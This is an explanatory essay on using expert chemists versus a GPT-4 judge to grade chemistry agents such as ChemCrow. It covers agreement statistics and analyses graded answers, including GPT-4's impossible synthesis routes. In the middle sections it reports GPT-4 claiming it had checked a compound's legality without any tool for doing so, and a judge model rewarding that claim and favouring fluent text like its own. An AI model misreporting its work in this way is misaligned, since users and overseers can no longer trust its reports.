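# Expert chemists and language-model judges in grading chemistry agents

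## How a chemistry answer is produced and graded

A chemistry agent is a language model that works on chemistry problems by calling software, such as a molecule database or a program that predicts reactions, and reading the results. Researchers use these agents to plan syntheses, predict products, check hazards and sometimes drive laboratory robots. A plain model answers the same requests from its training alone. Testing whether the software helps requires grading the answers, and many of these requests have no answer key. Expert chemists can grade the answers, but this is slow and expensive. A second language model, called a model judge, can do it in seconds.

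In an early test, chemists and a language model graded the same answers and reached different conclusions. *ChemCrow* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Four chemists and a separate instance of GPT-4, called EvaluatorGPT, graded answers from the agent and from GPT-4 alone. The chemists clearly preferred the agent's answers, but EvaluatorGPT did not.

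### Synthesis plans and the notation for molecules

Many tasks in this field require a synthesis plan, which lists starting materials that a laboratory can buy, the reactions that turn them into a target molecule, and the conditions for each reaction. A plan can have just one step. For example, Bran and colleagues report making the insect repellent DEET by reacting diethylamine with 3-methylbenzoyl chloride in a common solvent for an hour at 25 °C. The nitrogen of the diethylamine replaces the chlorine. A mass spectrometer, which measures the mass of molecules, then gave a signal at 192.14, where the expected signal for DEET is 192.

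Changing a few characters in a reagent's name can ruin the plan. If triethylamine replaces diethylamine, the plan fails because the nitrogen in triethylamine has no hydrogen to lose and cannot form the bond that DEET needs. If 4-methylbenzoyl chloride replaces 3-methylbenzoyl chloride, the reaction works but makes the wrong compound, which differs from DEET only in the position of one group on its ring. That compound has the same mass as DEET, so the mass reading alone would not expose the error. Both faulty plans read as smoothly as the right one. Longer plans are more fragile because the product of each step is the starting material of the next. If every step of a six-step plan had a 90% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the whole plan would be sound only about 53% of the time.

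Language models handle molecules as text, mostly in two notations. An IUPAC name, which follows the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, lists the groups on a molecule's skeleton and their numbered positions. A SMILES string is a compact line of symbols that traces the molecule atom by atom. One ChemCrow task concerns a molecule with the IUPAC name 1-chloro-4-ethynylbenzene and the SMILES string `C#Cc1ccc(Cl)cc1`. In the string, `#` marks a triple bond, each lowercase `c` is a carbon in a benzene-type ring, the two `1`s mark the atoms that join to close the ring, and the parentheses enclose a side branch, here a chlorine atom. Most hydrogens are left out. Moving the chlorine by one ring atom changes the string to `C#Cc1cccc(Cl)c1`, which describes a different compound with the same characters in a different order.

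Translation between the two notations follows strict rules, and ordinary software does it well. The free program OPSIN, for example, turns IUPAC names into structures. Bran and colleagues point out that GPT-4 could not translate consistently, which they attribute to language models' reliance on next-word prediction. Readers would have trouble noticing the errors without drawing the structures, so Bran and colleagues converted the names and strings in the answers into drawings for their expert panel.

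### The agent loop

ChemCrow uses the method from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model alternates between thoughts and actions. A thought is a passage of reasoning that the model adds to its own working text, and it changes nothing outside that text. An action is a request to a tool, and the tool's reply, called the observation, is added to the text before the next thought. In ChemCrow, the model writes a thought, the name of a tool and the input for it. Text generation then pauses while a program runs the tool and returns the result as the observation. The cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the same loop, with a cap on the number of rounds in case no answer comes.

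ChemCrow followed this loop for the chlorine compound above. The task was to predict the compound's product with Lindlar's catalyst, which normally reduces a triple bond only to a double bond, then with plain palladium, and to explain the difference. ChemCrow looked up the compound's SMILES string, called a reaction predictor once for each catalyst, searched the literature and wrote its explanation.

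Bran and colleagues ran this task five times to see how consistent the answers would be. They report that the tools gave the correct products every time. In two of the runs, however, the model misread the string of the second product, mistook a side chain with only single bonds for a "trans-alkene", and based its explanation of the chemistry on that mistake. All five answers also wrongly call the first product a "cis-alkene", the textbook phrase for what Lindlar's catalyst makes. Cis and trans describe how groups sit across a double bond, but the double bond in this molecule is at the very end of the chain, where the distinction does not exist. An answer can therefore be wrong even when the tool output is correct, and the error may sound correct.

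Tools remove one large source of error. Yao and colleagues read a sample of 200 worked answers to trivia-type questions, half from their method, which uses tools, and half from a model that reasoned without looking anything up. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without tools and none of the failures with them. With tools, the most common failure was faulty reasoning, at 47%. Inventions also appeared in the reasoning behind 14% of the correct answers without tools and 6% of those with tools. A grader who checks only the final answer would miss these.

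### Ways of using a model as judge

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three common set-ups, which can be combined: grading a single answer, comparing two answers, and grading with a reference answer. Comparison picks up small differences that separate scores miss, but the number of pairs grows fast, from 15 for six systems to 190 for twenty. Grading single answers requires fewer judgments but is less stable, because the whole scale may shift when the judge model changes. EvaluatorGPT combined the first two set-ups. It read both answers in one prompt and graded each from 1 to 10, without a reference answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests both prompted judges and reward models, which are networks that output only a score. A reward model scores each answer separately, and the answer with the higher score wins.

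A reference answer is a solution known to be correct, which the judge can compare with the answer it is grading. Where nobody has written one, the judge can be made to produce a substitute. Zheng and colleagues tried this on ten maths questions, each judged twice with the order of the answers swapped. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems that it solved when asked separately. When told to solve the problem before grading, but with the answers already in view, it failed in 6 of 20 and often repeated the mistake it was supposed to catch. When GPT-4 solved the problem in a separate prompt and then received its own solution as the reference, failures fell to 3 of 20. Ten elementary questions are too few to give a reliable failure rate, but the differences between the prompts suggest that seeing an answer sways the judge towards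 it. A reference written by the judge can help only where the judge is able to solve the problem.

The remaining choice is whether the judge gives one overall grade or uses a rubric, a list of separate criteria to mark as met or not met. For the DEET plan, a chemist might write three criteria: the amine is diethylamine, the acid chloride has its methyl group at position 3, and the solvent does not react with either. A judge giving an overall grade must decide how much a wrong starting material should weigh against clear prose. Experts make that decision in advance when they write a rubric, but they have to spend time on one for every task.

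Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-Eval*, took a path between the two. Their judge scores one quality at a time, say the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, following evaluation steps that the model has written for itself. Since models tend to hand out the same whole number again and again, the final score is an average over the possible scores, each weighted by its probability:

score = Σ p(sᵢ) × sᵢ

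These probabilities were not available for GPT-4 at the time, so the researchers sampled its score 20 times and averaged the results. Fifteen 4s and five 3s, for example, would give 3.75. Developers later built judges that grade against an explicit rubric; *FairJudge* (2026) gives Prometheus, Auto-J and M-Prometheus as examples.

### Measures of agreement

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human experts. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which two graders give the same verdict. It is a weak measure when one verdict is much more common than the other, because two graders who pass nearly every answer will nearly always agree, regardless of how much chemistry they know.

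Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that the graders' marking habits would produce anyway. They share one form,

(pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the raw agreement and pₑ the agreement to expect by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They differ over pₑ. Cohen's kappa takes each grader's own pass rate and asks how often the two would coincide if both gave out their passes blindly. Gwet's AC1 takes the average pass rate of the two graders, π, and for pass-or-fail verdicts sets pₑ = 2π(1 − π), which shrinks towards zero as passing becomes nearly universal. (A weighted version, AC2, serves for grades on a scale.) The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed it because kappa can come out very low for graders who agree on almost everything.

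These measures can differ widely on the same set of grades. In an invented example, a chemist passes 90 of 100 answers and a lenient judge passes all 100, so raw agreement is 90%. For kappa, chance agreement is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. For AC1, the average pass rate is 0.95, so chance agreement is 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 and the coefficient is (0.9 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095), or about 0.89. The judge caught none of the ten wrong answers, so its false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers it marks as correct, is 100%.

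Suppose a stricter judge catches eight of the ten wrong answers and also fails eight good ones. Its raw agreement with the chemist is again 90%.

| | Lenient judge | Stricter judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Good answers failed | 0 of 90 | 8 of 90 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.56 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| False-pass rate | 100% | 20% |

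The useless judge scores slightly higher on AC1. The calculation is sound, since AC1 measures overall agreement and the two judges agree with the chemist equally often. But an agreement figure published without the false-pass rate doesn't show whether a judge can spot bad chemistry.

For grades on a scale, studies often report a rank correlation, which compares the order in which two graders place the answers. Spearman's coefficient is the correlation between the two graders' ranks. Kendall's is the share of answer pairs that the graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Both run from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. Neither reflects how high the grades are, so a judge whose grades are always three points above the chemist's gets a 1, even if the extra points lift failed answers over the pass mark.

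### GPT-4 as a grader in spring 2023

When Bran and colleagues released the ChemCrow preprint in April 2023, grading by GPT-4 was a few weeks old and looked promising. Liu and colleagues had submitted *G-Eval* on 29 March. On a standard set of news summaries with human ratings, their GPT-4 judge reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human raters. The best earlier method reached 0.474, and versions of ROUGE, a long-established count of words shared with a reference text, reached about 0.2 or less. Bran and colleagues cite *G-Eval*, under its earlier title, as a model for their own evaluation. *G-Eval* also gave an early hint of self-preference, the tendency of a judge to overrate text like its own.

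A day after *G-Eval* appeared, the Vicuna Team (2023) released an open chatbot and used GPT-4 to rate its answers to 80 questions against those of rival systems, for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. They called the exercise "fun and non-scientific" and found that GPT-4 was a poor judge of coding and maths. They did not mention chemistry, but a synthesis plan is more like a proof than a piece of descriptive writing.

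The main evidence for grading with a language model came in June, too late to have informed ChemCrow. Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 two-part questions, the MT-Bench set, in eight categories from roleplay to science. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Including ties, the figures drop to 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. Agreement was about 70% when the two chatbots were close in quality and approached 100% when one was far better.

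These numbers justify considerable trust in GPT-4 as a stand-in for human preferences in general chat. However, they measure only raw agreement on preferences, which can be sound or unsound but not true or false. When voters had disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The voters found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 can help people judge better. But explanations that persuaded voters only by being fluent would produce the same figures, and preference votes cannot be used to determine whether judgment improved.

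## The ChemCrow comparison: design, results and limits

Bran and colleagues revised their experiment between the first preprint and the journal article, and the model judge's scores changed too. In the April 2023 preprint, the researchers graded the answers to 12 tasks themselves, and the model judge, EvaluatorGPT, scored ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 about equally. The later versions had 14 tasks and a panel of expert chemists, and EvaluatorGPT rated plain GPT-4 higher on average. The human graders clearly favoured ChemCrow both times.

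ChemCrow and GPT-4 still received the same request, but GPT-4 also received an instruction to act as an expert chemist. Since ChemCrow also ran on GPT-4, the two systems differed mainly in ChemCrow's tools and the loop that called them.

### The April 2023 preprint

The human graders gave ChemCrow an average of 9.25 for factual accuracy and GPT-4 an average of 4.79. For task completion, the averages were 9.62 and 6.87. The gap was 4.46 points on accuracy but only 2.75 on completion, so in the graders' view GPT-4 completed a good part of the tasks but got much of the chemistry wrong. The graders had built ChemCrow and had an interest in its success, so the true gap may be smaller.

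The judge's grades look very different. These are nine of the pairs:

| Task | ChemCrow | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Make atorvastatin and give the cost | 9 | 6 |
| Add hydrogen bromide with and without a peroxide | 9 | 8 |
| Find a non-toxic relative of a toxic molecule | 7 | 8 |
| Make acetaminophen and give the prices | 8 | 9 |
| Compare two palladium catalysts | 7 | 9 |
| Find a relative of paracetamol without a methylamide group | 9 | 7 |
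| Find a new relative of the antibiotic trovafloxacin | 9 | 7 |
| Decide whether an ether-forming reaction will work | 7 | 9 |
| Propose a compound similar to a nerve agent | 7 | 9 |

In two further tasks, ChemCrow got an 8 to GPT-4's 9 and a 9 to GPT-4's 5. Over these 11 tasks, ChemCrow averaged 8.1 and GPT-4 7.8, but GPT-4 won six tasks and ChemCrow five. In the twelfth task, about a boiling point, the judge gave ChemCrow a 6 and called GPT-4's answer "more accurate". If that counts as a win for GPT-4, GPT-4 leads seven to five. If each task were a coin toss, GPT-4 would have a lead at least that large about 39% of the time.

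The judge also gave the higher-graded answer a 9 in 10 of the 11 pairs and an 8 in the other. Bran and colleagues had asked it to explain "why not a perfect grade", which implies that no answer deserves a 10. It looks as though the judge picked a winner, gave it a 9 and put the other answer somewhat lower. If so, a 9 for a wrong synthesis means only that the judge ranked it above the other answer in the pair, and the average grades mostly reflect how often each system won.

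### The judge's instructions and comments

In the preprint, Bran and colleagues asked EvaluatorGPT to play a chemistry teacher with two students and to focus only on "the quality and clarity of the thought process" and "whether the solution addresses the full given problem". Neither criterion mentions correct chemistry. The second could be read as ruling out a wrong synthesis, since it does not solve the problem, but taken literally, the instructions allow a high grade for an answer that is clear, complete and false.

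The atorvastatin task suggests that the judge often took instructions literally. Both systems were asked how to make this cholesterol drug and what it would cost. The judge gave ChemCrow 9 and GPT-4 6 because GPT-4 had left out names of substances and their prices. This matches the human graders' general preference for ChemCrow, although a grader could notice the missing prices without knowing any chemistry.

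The same thing happened in the trovafloxacin task. GPT-4 wrote that it could not search databases to confirm that its molecule was new, and it lost marks for that. It had also started from the wrong structure for trovafloxacin, with a methylpiperazine ring that is absent from the structure ChemCrow had looked up. The judge was given both structures but did not comment on the difference.

In the acetaminophen (paracetamol) task, the same habit led the judge to prefer the wrong answer. ChemCrow proposed the standard route, reacting 4-aminophenol with acetic anhydride. GPT-4 proposed reacting phenol with acetic anhydride, which cannot produce acetaminophen because the drug contains nitrogen and neither starting material does. The judge gave GPT-4 a 9 and ChemCrow an 8. It marked ChemCrow down for finding no supplier for acetic anhydride and offering no safety advice, and praised GPT-4 for its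 rough prices and warnings. The judge noted that GPT-4 had not mentioned the 4-aminophenol method, but treated this as a missing detail.

GPT-4 also outscored ChemCrow, 9 to 7, on a task comparing two palladium catalysts, although its answer was wrong. It gave the same product for both catalysts, but plain palladium takes the reaction a stage further. ChemCrow's tools had found the two correct products, and it lost points partly for identifying them by registry numbers. That complaint has some basis, since the request asked for ordinary names where possible, but it concerns the presentation of a correct result.

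The judge did not always keep to its two criteria. In the boiling-point task, it assessed the chemistry despite its instructions, and got it wrong. The task asked about the product of isoamyl acetate and ethanol, which can exchange parts to give ethyl acetate and isoamyl alcohol. ChemCrow reported 130 °C, the boiling point of isoamyl alcohol, and so gave half of a full answer. GPT-4 named ethyl isovalerate as the main product, with isoamyl alcohol as a by-product. The judge wrote that GPT-4 had "correctly identified the possible reaction product" and questioned the accuracy of ChemCrow's figure. But the formulas GPT-4 gave for the four substances do not balance, because the starting materials contain nine carbon atoms in total and the supposed products contain twelve.

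The language-model judge did something similar on a smaller scale in the hydrogen bromide task. It corrected GPT-4's formula for the peroxide, apparently by comparing it with ChemCrow's, but did not correct a worse mistake. GPT-4 had placed the bromine in its second product on a carbon atom outside the double bond where the reaction takes place.

The judge also gave GPT-4 credit for claiming work it could not have done. In the nerve-agent task, GPT-4 wrote that "after checking" its compound appeared to be legal, but it had no tool for checking. The judge gave it a 9 and marked ChemCrow down for not ensuring that its own compound was legal. In the search for a non-toxic molecule, ChemCrow reported that it had found no safety data and could not confirm that its proposal was non-toxic. The judge marked this down as a failure to address the full problem. Penalizing a system for admitting what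 it does not know is a serious fault in a grader of scientific advice.

### The later versions

Bran and colleagues then strengthened the human evaluation. In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, four expert chemists graded each answer on the correctness of its chemistry, the quality of its reasoning and how fully it completed the task. They also said which of the two answers they found more satisfying.

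To keep the chemists from recognising the systems, the researchers randomised the order of the two answers for each task and added a step that summarised ChemCrow's output, since its visible sequence of thoughts and tool calls would have identified it. The summaries made the answers harder to tell apart, but the chemists may still have been able to do so, because ChemCrow's plans often give exact quantities and temperatures where GPT-4's give general advice.

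Thirteen of the 14 tasks received grades. The exception was a request for a molecule similar to nitroglycerin. ChemCrow found that the molecule was explosive and stopped with a warning, so there was nothing to compare.

The chemists scored ChemCrow higher on all three criteria, and its advantage was greatest on the harder tasks. EvaluatorGPT rated GPT-4 higher on average. The researchers show these averages in a chart, and the supplement gives scores for individual tasks only in images. The chemists' scores there are averages across all four chemists, so readers can't see whether they disagreed.

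The chemists preferred GPT-4 to ChemCrow on easy tasks with well-known targets, such as DEET, paracetamol and aspirin. Bran and colleagues explain that GPT-4 had memorised these syntheses from its training data and could therefore give fuller answers. This preference makes the panel more credible, because graders who simply recognised and rewarded ChemCrow would not have preferred GPT-4 on the tasks where a plain model should do well. It also suggests that chemists value a full answer, as long as the chemistry is correct.

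ChemCrow's route to DEET worked in the laboratory, so the chemists' preference for GPT-4's answer does not mean that the agent's plan was wrong. Their preference on paracetamol is more puzzling. If they read the phenol route from the preprint, they preferred an impossible synthesis. But they may equally well have read a fresh run of GPT-4 that gave the standard route, which would make their preference reasonable.

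In the abstract, Bran and colleagues report only that GPT-4, used as a judge, could not tell ChemCrow's work apart from clearly wrong answers by plain GPT-4. That describes the April preprint well, where the grades were nearly even. But in the body of the later version, they report that the judge, EvaluatorGPT, rated GPT-4 the better model on average. This matters when choosing a grading method, because a judge that prefers the worse system produces a clear but wrong ranking, while one that cannot distinguish the two produces a tie, which might prompt a closer look.

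Thirteen tasks are too few to decide between these two descriptions by counting wins. One system would have to win at least 11 of the 13 to reach the usual 5% significance threshold in a two-sided sign test, which compares the number of wins with what tosses of a fair coin would produce.

The later text also describes the judge's instructions slightly differently. According to Bran and colleagues, EvaluatorGPT graded whether an answer addressed the task and whether "the overall thought process is correct". "Correct" could cover chemistry, while the preprint's "quality and clarity" hardly does. The researchers may have changed the prompt or just paraphrased it loosely. If they did change it, the judge's grades shifted in GPT-4's favour even though the new criterion should have helped ChemCrow.

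### Four explanations

At least four things could have produced the judge's grades, and each calls for a different remedy.

The judge may have followed its instructions. If so, the prompt is at fault, and the 9 for the phenol route is an accurate grade for clarity and coverage. The human scores allow a rough test of this, because "task completion" is close to the judge's second criterion. The human graders put ChemCrow 2.75 points ahead on completion in the preprint, while the judge put it ahead by about 0.3. If completion meant the same thing in both sets of grades, the instructions explain why the judge neglected accuracy but not the rest of the disagreement. However, the human graders may have counted a wrong synthesis as incomplete.

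Another possibility is that the judge did not know enough chemistry. GPT-4 has the same knowledge when it grades as when it answers, so it may not recognize its own mistakes. This explanation fits the boiling-point task, where the judge tried to assess the product and failed. It fits the acetaminophen task less well, because the standard route to such a common drug is in textbooks and ChemCrow's answer had placed it in the judge's prompt. But GPT-4 had written the phenol route when asked for a synthesis, so it did not reliably use whatever it knew.

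A third explanation is style bias, in which length, fluency, confidence or layout changes a grade even though the content is the same. Bran and colleagues stress this explanation along with missing knowledge, and write that EvaluatorGPT relied on the fluency and apparent completeness of GPT-4's answers. ChemCrow also lost marks for registry numbers, which suggests the same bias. But its terse, tool-heavy answers still won five of the 11 tasks in the preprint, so any such bias was weak enough for a price missing from GPT-4's answer to outweigh it.

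The last possible explanation is self-preference. EvaluatorGPT was an instance of the model that had written the plain answers, and it may have overrated text like its own. This is hard to assess because GPT-4 also wrote ChemCrow's thoughts and conclusions, so self-preference could favour the plain answers only to the extent that tool output made ChemCrow's look unfamiliar. Self-preference also overlaps with missing knowledge, since GPT-4 may rate a claim it would make itself as true for the same reason that the claim is familiar.

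These explanations predict different results if an experimenter changes one element and leaves the others alone:

| If the only cause is | Prompt demands correct chemistry | Judge knows more chemistry | Judge comes from another developer but knows no more chemistry | Both answers rewritten in one style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instructions | ChemCrow gains | Little change | Little change | Little change |
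| Missing knowledge | Little change | ChemCrow gains | Little change | Little change |
| Style bias | Little change | GPT-4 keeps its advantage | GPT-4 keeps its advantage if the new judge has the same tastes | GPT-4 loses its advantage |
| Self-preference | Little change | Depends on whether the judge is related to GPT-4 | GPT-4 loses its advantage | GPT-4's advantage shrinks if a third model does the rewriting |

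Rewriting the answers cannot separate style bias from self-preference, because it removes both the fluent prose and the features typical of GPT-4's writing. Using a judge model from another developer separates them better, though both developers' models may favor fluent, well-ordered text.

Changing one element at a time can also mislead when two causes work together. Suppose the instructions discouraged the judge from checking the chemistry, and the judge also knew too little to check it. Better instructions alone would change little because the judge still could not find the errors, and a more knowledgeable judge with the original instructions would still grade clarity. An experimenter who tried each remedy separately might conclude that neither cause mattered.

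A proper test would therefore vary the elements in combination. Two prompts, three judges, two presentation styles, both answer orders and 13 tasks would require 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 13 = 312 judgments, which is a small job for a language model. The chemists would not need to grade anything again, as long as somebody checked that the rewriting had not changed the chemistry. The material is public. According to its description, the study's code repository, ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow-runs*, contains all the notebooks for the experiments.

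### Further limits of the design

The chemists had drawings of the molecules, which can make a wrong structure easy to spot, while EvaluatorGPT worked from text. Bran and colleagues describe the random order and the summary step as measures for the human evaluation and do not say whether the judge's copies had them. In the preprint, the judge's copies clearly had neither, since ChemCrow was "Student 1" in every task and the judge's comments refer to the agent's intermediate steps, such as a failed web search. This fixed order would have helped GPT-4 in every task if the judge tended to favour the second answer it read.

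The researchers also report that, to prepare the drawings for the panel, they had to do a good deal of interpretation on some of GPT-4's answers, because the name of a compound did not match the reaction that was supposed to make it. Some answers could be read in several ways, so GPT-4's grades could have depended on how generously the researchers read them.

The people who built ChemCrow also developed the tasks, working with expert chemists. Several tasks require prices, suppliers or patent status, which an agent with the right database can look up but a plain model can only guess. Some are also worded for a solver with tools. The request about the ether-forming reaction includes an instruction to obtain SMILES strings with tools rather than guess them, an instruction plain GPT-4 could not follow. Part of ChemCrow's lead on completion therefore reflects access to information rather than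 better chemistry. Bran and colleagues acknowledge "implicit bias in task selection".

The same ether task also gives a reason to doubt very high grades for ChemCrow. GPT-4 called 2-bromo-2-methylpropane a primary halide, when it is tertiary, and wrote a string for the other reactant that describes a different compound. ChemCrow handled the names and strings properly. Both systems then concluded that the reaction would run without problems. A chemist would first want to know the conditions, because with a base present this bromide readily loses hydrogen bromide and becomes a gas instead of forming the ether. The judge scored GPT-4 higher, 9 to 7, and did not mention this problem in either answer.

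The researchers used one judge model and, for nearly every task, published one run of each system. ChemCrow's explanation of its results varied across the five repeat runs of the catalyst task. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to a low 0.1, but they note that users have limited control over a closed model. The results therefore reflect GPT-4 as its developer offered it in 2023.

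The change in the judge's verdict between versions is also hard to interpret because the researchers changed the tools and tasks as well as the graders and precautions. The later ChemCrow could, for example, start a synthesis on a robotic platform. The researchers dropped the searches for a non-toxic molecule and for a relative of trovafloxacin, along with the nerve-agent request. Seven of the 14 later tasks were requests for a synthesis of a particular compound. In the preprint, ChemCrow had won the trovafloxacin task because GPT-4 stated that it could not do part of it. A model without tools seldom gives such an answer to a synthesis request, since it can always write a plausible series of steps. The new mix of tasks alone might have turned a near tie into a preference for GPT-4.

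### The case against GPT-4 as a judge of facts

Bran and colleagues conclude that when GPT-4 lacks the understanding to answer a question, it also lacks the understanding to grade the answers. They call it "unusable for the benchmarking of LLM capabilities whenever factuality plays key roles".

The argument behind this is stronger than 13 tasks might suggest. Developers give a model tools because it is unreliable on certain kinds of problem without them. A judge built on the same model is likely to be unreliable on the same problems, which are where the comparison between agent and plain model matters most. Random mistakes by the judge would cancel out over hundreds of tasks, but mistakes that come from the same gaps in knowledge as those in the answers would favour the plain model each time, and a larger test would only make the wrong result look more certain. A team that had relied on EvaluatorGPT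 alone would have concluded that ChemCrow's tools, 17 of them in a later preprint, added nothing of value.

Whichever of the four explanations is right, EvaluatorGPT with this prompt was unfit to decide whether the chemistry was sound. It gave an impossible synthesis 9 out of 10 and ranked it above a correct one. Anyone can check that phenol contains no nitrogen, regardless of any doubts about the human graders or the choice of tasks.

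The claim about the cause of the judge's failure is weaker. The supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* attributes the failure to both missing knowledge and a preference for wordy, fluent answers. But the boiling-point answer contained everything the judge needed to reject it. Adding up the carbon atoms in four printed formulas takes much less knowledge than predicting the product, so the judge could probably have made this check, and an explicit request to balance the equation might have been enough. The experiment doesn't show how many of the judge's errors were of this kind and how many came from missing knowledge. The supplement also notes that without a model judge, human graders limit the pace and scale of testing.

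## One answer read by both graders: the Takemoto catalyst

Bran and colleagues use one task, a synthesis plan for Takemoto's organocatalyst, to illustrate how the graders disagree. EvaluatorGPT gave ChemCrow's answer a 7 and GPT-4's answer a 9. The chemists rated ChemCrow's answer highly and found that GPT-4's route does not lead to the target. Both answers are public, so anyone can check them.

### The target and ChemCrow's single step

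Takemoto's organocatalyst is a small organic molecule that speeds up certain reactions and steers them towards one of two mirror-image products. At its centre is a thiourea group, a carbon atom with a double bond to sulfur and single bonds to two nitrogens. One nitrogen carries a benzene ring with two trifluoromethyl groups (CF₃). The other carries a cyclohexane, a ring of six carbons with only single bonds. The next carbon in that ring carries a dimethylamino group, which is a nitrogen with two methyl groups. The molecule has three nitrogens, one sulfur and no oxygen.

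Two carbons in the cyclohexane ring are stereocentres, meaning that each has four different attachments that can be arranged in two mirror-image ways, labelled R and S. The target is the (1R,2R) form, in which the two nitrogens attached to the ring point to opposite faces of it, an arrangement called trans. Its mirror image, the (1S,2S) form, is also trans.

ChemCrow proposed a single reaction between an amine and an isothiocyanate, a compound containing the group N=C=S. The amine's nitrogen bonds to the carbon of that group and passes a hydrogen to the group's nitrogen, which produces a thiourea. Here the isothiocyanate carries the fluorinated benzene ring, and the amine is a cyclohexane with an NH₂ group and a dimethylamino group on neighbouring carbons. Only the NH₂ nitrogen has hydrogens to transfer, so the dimethylamino group remains unchanged. The reactants' formulas, C₉H₃F₆NS and C₈H₁₈N₂,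 add up to the target's formula, C₁₇H₂₁F₆N₃S.

Nearly all of this answer came from a tool. In the notebook that ur-whitelab published for the task, a planning program found 30 routes, selected one and wrote the procedure, with amounts, solvent, temperature and time. ChemCrow copied the procedure with small edits. The program's heading listed 500 mg of product, although 0.3 millimoles of the amine can give at most about 124 mg. ChemCrow left out the 500 mg figure, so neither grader saw it.

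Bran and colleagues also ran the reaction on a robot. A user first had to explain how to handle an ingredient that the robot did not recognise, and the system raised the solvent from 0.2 ml to about 15 ml. The researchers report a mass signal of 413.14 for the molecule plus one proton, but that is the mass of the molecule alone. With the proton, it should be 414.14. Their figures for two related catalysts correctly include the proton, so this is probably an error in the write-up. The mass is the only measurement they give for this product, and it cannot distinguish the target from its mirror image.

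ChemCrow's answer does not specify which mirror-image form of the starting amine to use. It calls the amine "trans", which describes both forms. A chemist who bought an equal mixture of the two would make an equal mixture of the catalyst and its mirror image, which would not favour either mirror-image form of the product.

### GPT-4's six steps

The expert analysis lists five faults in GPT-4's answer: inaccurate names that software cannot parse, reactions that need interpretation, a route that does not lead to the product, unnecessary protection, and a possible loss of the arrangement at a stereocentre. Bran and colleagues add that needless condensations (reactions that join molecules) take the route further from the target. They do not go through the steps one at a time, but comparing each step with the target's structure reveals more specific faults.

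**Step 1.** GPT-4 starts from a cyclohexane with a dimethylamino group and an alcohol group (OH) on neighbouring carbons. The target needs a second nitrogen where the alcohol is, but none of the six steps puts one there. GPT-4 covers the alcohol with TBS, a protecting group that temporarily keeps it out of later reactions. TBS contains silicon and six carbons, so the product should be a silyl ether with 14 carbons. GPT-4 calls it "(1R,2R)-(-)-2-(dimethylamino)-4,4-dimethyl-3-oxasilinane". Read literally, that name describes a compound with eight carbons and no cyclohexane, only a single ring made of carbon, oxygen and silicon. The "1R" label is also meaningless, because position 1 is a silicon atom with two hydrogens, which cannot be a stereocentre.

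**Step 2.** GPT-4 proposes turning the dimethylamino group into an isothiocyanate. The usual way to make an isothiocyanate from an amine starts with an NH₂ group, which loses both hydrogens. This nitrogen has two methyl groups instead. Even if a reaction could remove them, it would destroy the dimethylamino group, which the target has to keep. The experts' concern about the stereocentre also applies here, because the isothiocyanate is attached to one.

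The idea behind this step is reasonable. A chemist can make a thiourea with the isothiocyanate on the cyclohexane side and the amine on the benzene side, the reverse of ChemCrow's plan. GPT-4's version would have worked in theory if it had started from ChemCrow's amine and converted the NH₂ group to an isothiocyanate.

In step 3, GPT-4 proposes making 3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)phenylamine from 3,5-bis(trifluoromethyl)aniline. These are two names for the same compound, so there is nothing to make. GPT-4 then adds another protecting group, Boc, to the nitrogen. Boc generally makes a nitrogen less reactive, but this nitrogen has to react in the next step.

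In step 4, the protected aniline reacts with carbon disulfide and a base, supposedly to give a thiourea. A thiourea contains two nitrogens, but the protected aniline has one, and neither carbon disulfide nor the base has any. GPT-4's phenol route to acetaminophen in the April preprint also lacked a source of nitrogen.

**Step 5.** GPT-4 couples "the two protected thiourea derivatives" from steps 2 and 4, although its answer lists an isothiocyanate as the product of step 2. If the two compounds joined, the product would contain two carbon–sulfur double bonds, but the target has only one.

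Step 6, the last in GPT-4's answer, removes both protecting groups and is supposed to give the target. Removing a protecting group restores the group it protected, so this step brings back an alcohol that the target does not contain. Even if every reaction worked as described, the product would be C₁₆H₁₇F₆N₃OS₂, which has an extra oxygen and a second sulfur and lacks the target's dimethylamino group. Its mass would be about 445 instead of 413, so a mass spectrometer would reveal the mistake.

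### What the judge praised

According to EvaluatorGPT, GPT-4's answer addressed "stereochemistry and protecting group strategies", was "well-organized" and showed "a deep understanding of organic synthesis". Each point has an obvious source in the answer's wording. GPT-4's answer uses the label (1R,2R) six times and some form of the word "protect" nine times, while ChemCrow's uses the label once and never uses "protect". GPT-4 numbered its steps and linked them with "next", "in a separate reaction", "now" and "finally". It also used the phrase "a stepwise approach", and the judge praised "a detailed stepwise approach".

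These matches do not prove that the judge relied on the wording, because it could have written the same comment after checking a sound route. But this route fails at several points, so the judge's praise for deep understanding cannot have come from a successful check of the chemistry.

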